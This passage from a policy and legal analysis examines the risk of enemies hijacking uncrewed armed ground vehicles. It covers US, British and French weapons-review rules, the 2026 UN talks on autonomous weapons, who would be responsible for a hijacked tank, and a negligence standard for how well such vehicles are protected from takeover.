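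CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That could help against hijacking, because reviewers would have to examine the software even when it runs on a vehicle they have already approved. Just Security, a law and policy site, argued in July that the directive needs tighter definitions but not an overhaul.

Other official documents point towards faster fielding and less human control. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, approved in April, says the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets by itself and that a human always remains in the loop for critical decisions. Both statements can be true, since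 the doctrine describes a possible future.

On 30 September Secretary of War Pete Hegseth launched Project Agincourt to prepare a new command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. The next day the Army's acting secretary ordered faster fielding of autonomous combat vehicles by fiscal year 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. That fiscal year begins in October 2027, so vehicles could reach units before DARPA's SABER programme has finished studying attacks on their software.

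A Senate bill would create a similar command and give it authority over operational testing. The people who want the weapons quickly would also oversee the tests. This might make tests more realistic, but it would weaken independent scrutiny that staff cuts have already reduced.

Approval rules are changing fastest for counter-drone weapons. Under a memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September, lawyers should review such a weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and commanders must weigh the danger of delay alongside the danger of using it. The armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Moving an approved turret from a crewed truck to an uncrewed tank should count as such a change, because the turret would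 join a different internal network and nobody would be on board to stop it.

### Britain and France

The United Kingdom relies on general principles and risk management more than on a special review for autonomous weapons. In its 2022 policy on military AI, the Ministry of Defence ruled out weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" and required AI systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. A 2024 directive, JSP 936, requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI and to manage its risks throughout a system's life.

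In principle, this approach suits the risk of hijacking better than the American one does. A remotely driven vehicle with some AI would fall under JSP 936 even if a person fired every shot. A vehicle with no AI would not, though its control link could still be unprotected.

In 2021 France's Defence Ethics Committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted lethal weapons with some autonomous functions, as long as humans stay in command. An uncrewed tank that drives itself and needs human approval to fire would probably be acceptable, but buyers cannot use the committee's distinction to judge how hard the tank should be to take over.

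### Must lawyers consider hijacking?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires member states that study, develop or acquire a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The Protocol binds Britain and France. The United States never ratified it, but the Pentagon requires legal reviews of new weapons under its own rules.

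Article 36 does not mention hijacking, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the article applies to it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) writes in its commentary on the Protocol that a state need not foresee every misuse of a weapon, because almost any weapon can be misused. A rifle does not become an illegal weapon when it is stolen, and the same seems true of a hijacked tank.

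The other side has the better argument when hijacking is easy. Reviewers have to consider how a weapon will perform in its expected use, and an uncrewed tank will face an enemy who jams, spoofs and tries to break into its systems. The Protocol also prohibits attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military target. If an enemy with ordinary equipment could regularly redirect a vehicle's gun, the vehicle's owner could hardly claim that the gun meets this requirement.

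The reviewers' decision should depend on how likely a takeover is. If a vehicle accepts unsigned commands and will operate near a town, they should object or restrict its use. If only a foreign intelligence service could get in, after months of work, the remaining risk looks more like that of ordinary misuse. Reviewers can tell these cases apart only if they receive the red team's results. Most states keep their reviews secret, so outsiders cannot check whether reviewers receive those results. A review also becomes outdated when an update gives the software a new role in firing.

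### The UN talks in 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on particular weapons. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so one state can block an agreement. They adopted their most recent protocol in 2003.

In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an agreement without deciding whether it would be binding. By September 2026 more than 70 states considered the group's draft a good enough basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

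The experts met in March and again from 31 August. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries agreed at the end of the second session on a text that defines such weapons. In March, the US Congressional Research Service (2026) had noted that no agreed international definition existed. The text also affirms the need for meaningful human control, according to World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised*. Campaigners object that it does not go far enough on weapons designed to strike people.

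The text was weaker than earlier drafts because American and Russian delegates had removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike, РБК-Україна reported. The requirement would have made the kind of check used at Fort Knox an international expectation.

On 29 October, 163 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee to call for negotiations on "an instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and nine states abstained (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). An instrument can be a non-binding declaration, so the vote does not show that all 163 states want a treaty.

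The CCW's review conference in November was supposed to decide the next step. Peru's ambassador had proposed a draft protocol by 2028, while Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted one in 2027. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at about 2 a.m. on the last night, delegates were still considering a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. By 3.30 the word "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions were gone, and states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

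The new mandate runs for two years and lets the experts recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement". The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that campaigners called it a "watered-down mandate".

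Løvold, who works for a group that wants a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States. РБК-Україна reports that diplomats who spoke to the Guardian accused Russia of deliberate delay but said the American delegation had looked for a compromise. In both accounts, Russia blocked the stronger wording at the end.

### The case for and against a treaty

More than 100 states argued for new law, according to the Guardian. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) puts the number at nearly 100. Ukraine, China and Iran were among the states that supported a protocol or were ready to support one. Supporters say that autonomous weapons raise new problems and that armies are already using them.

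Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement. Some delegates thought that existing humanitarian law was enough. That law already forbids an attacker from using a captured tank against civilians, but it does not specify how well the owner must protect the tank from capture.

The ICRC wants a binding treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restricts the rest. In August, ICRC (2026) urged states to use the review conference to launch negotiations on a new protocol. After the conference, the ICRC said states had missed an opportunity.

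### Would the proposed rules stop a takeover?

CCW members have addressed hijacking once, in 2019, when they adopted 11 guiding principles. One asks states developing autonomous weapons to consider physical security and cybersecurity "against hacking or data spoofing". The principles are not binding and set no standard. Press accounts of the September 2026 text mention the definition and human control, but not protection against hijacking.

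Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover most of the hijacking risk, because nearly all armed ground robots in use today are remotely operated and would fall outside it. A hijacked robot would also meet a requirement for human control, since the hijacker would be controlling it. The treaty would have to require control by an authorised person and a way to verify that the person in control is authorised.

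If the rules required that a person be able to intervene, an enemy could try to abuse the stop command. Negotiators could require authentication for any such command, but no public draft seems to include this.

### Who answers for a hijacked vehicle?

No court appears to have ruled on a hijacked armed vehicle, so the answers below come from general rules. Suppose an enemy soldier captures a control station and drives an uncrewed tank into a crowded market.

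The attacker bears the main responsibility. Deliberately attacking civilians is a war crime, whoever owns the weapon. The attacker's state is responsible for the acts of its soldiers, and usually for those of hackers acting on its instructions or under its control. Proving who sent the commands could be difficult, particularly if the tank's records were destroyed with it.

The owning state would not normally be responsible for this attack, because it did not carry it out. It may still be responsible for its own failures. Additional Protocol I requires states to take feasible precautions to protect civilians, and sending a vehicle with a known weakness into a populated area could breach that duty.

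If the attacker only misleads the operator with a false image, the owning state's responsibility is more direct, because its own forces fired. Not every honest mistake violates the law, so investigators would ask whether the operator and commander had done what was feasible to verify the target.

The usual doctrine of command responsibility fits a hijacking badly because it makes commanders answer for crimes by people under their control, and the hijacker is not one of them. A commander can still be at fault for sending out a vehicle after being told that an enemy held its control station. American commanders must use autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons with appropriate care (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). But war crimes generally require more than carelessness, so a careless commander would more likely face discipline or a trial under national military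 law.

Victims would struggle to get compensation from the manufacturer, at least in the United States. Under a 1988 Supreme Court ruling, *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a military contractor can avoid liability for a design flaw if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the contractor warned the government about dangers known to it but not to the government. A supplier that hid a remote-access service like the one in Unitree's robot dog would fail the last condition.

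Even then, a court might refuse to hear a claim arising from combat. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Relatives sued the government and companies that helped build the ship's Aegis combat system, but an appeals court ruled against them in 1992. The United States later paid compensation without admitting liability. Families of people killed by a hijacked tank might likewise depend on a political settlement.

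### What counts as negligent protection?

No published standard defines when the protection of an armed vehicle is negligent. The most important factors would probably be what the owner knew, how easily it could have fixed the weakness, and how close civilians were.

| What happened | Was the owner negligent? |
|---|---|
| Testers reported a flaw, the army left it open, and an attacker used it | Very probably, because the army knew |
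| The control link accepted unsigned commands although its software offered signing | Probably, because the fix was cheap and public |
| A unit took ten minutes to report a captured station | Depends on training, and on whether the station's credentials should have expired sooner |
| An intelligence service altered a supplier's update, and the army's reasonable tests missed it | Probably not |
| An army skipped tests because its crewed vehicles were being destroyed | Disputed, since the law asks what was feasible at the time |

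American courts sometimes use a formula for negligence in ordinary accidents. A precaution is worth taking if its cost B is less than the reduction in the chance of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose better key storage costs $500 per vehicle, or $500,000 for a fleet of 1,000, and a hijacking would kill five people. If each death is valued at $10 million, the loss is $50 million, so the storage is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a hijacking over the fleet's life by more than 1 percentage point. Courts do not apply this formula to the law of war, and nobody can estimate the probability of a hijacking well without a known case. But turning on message signing costs so little that even a tiny reduction in risk would justify it.
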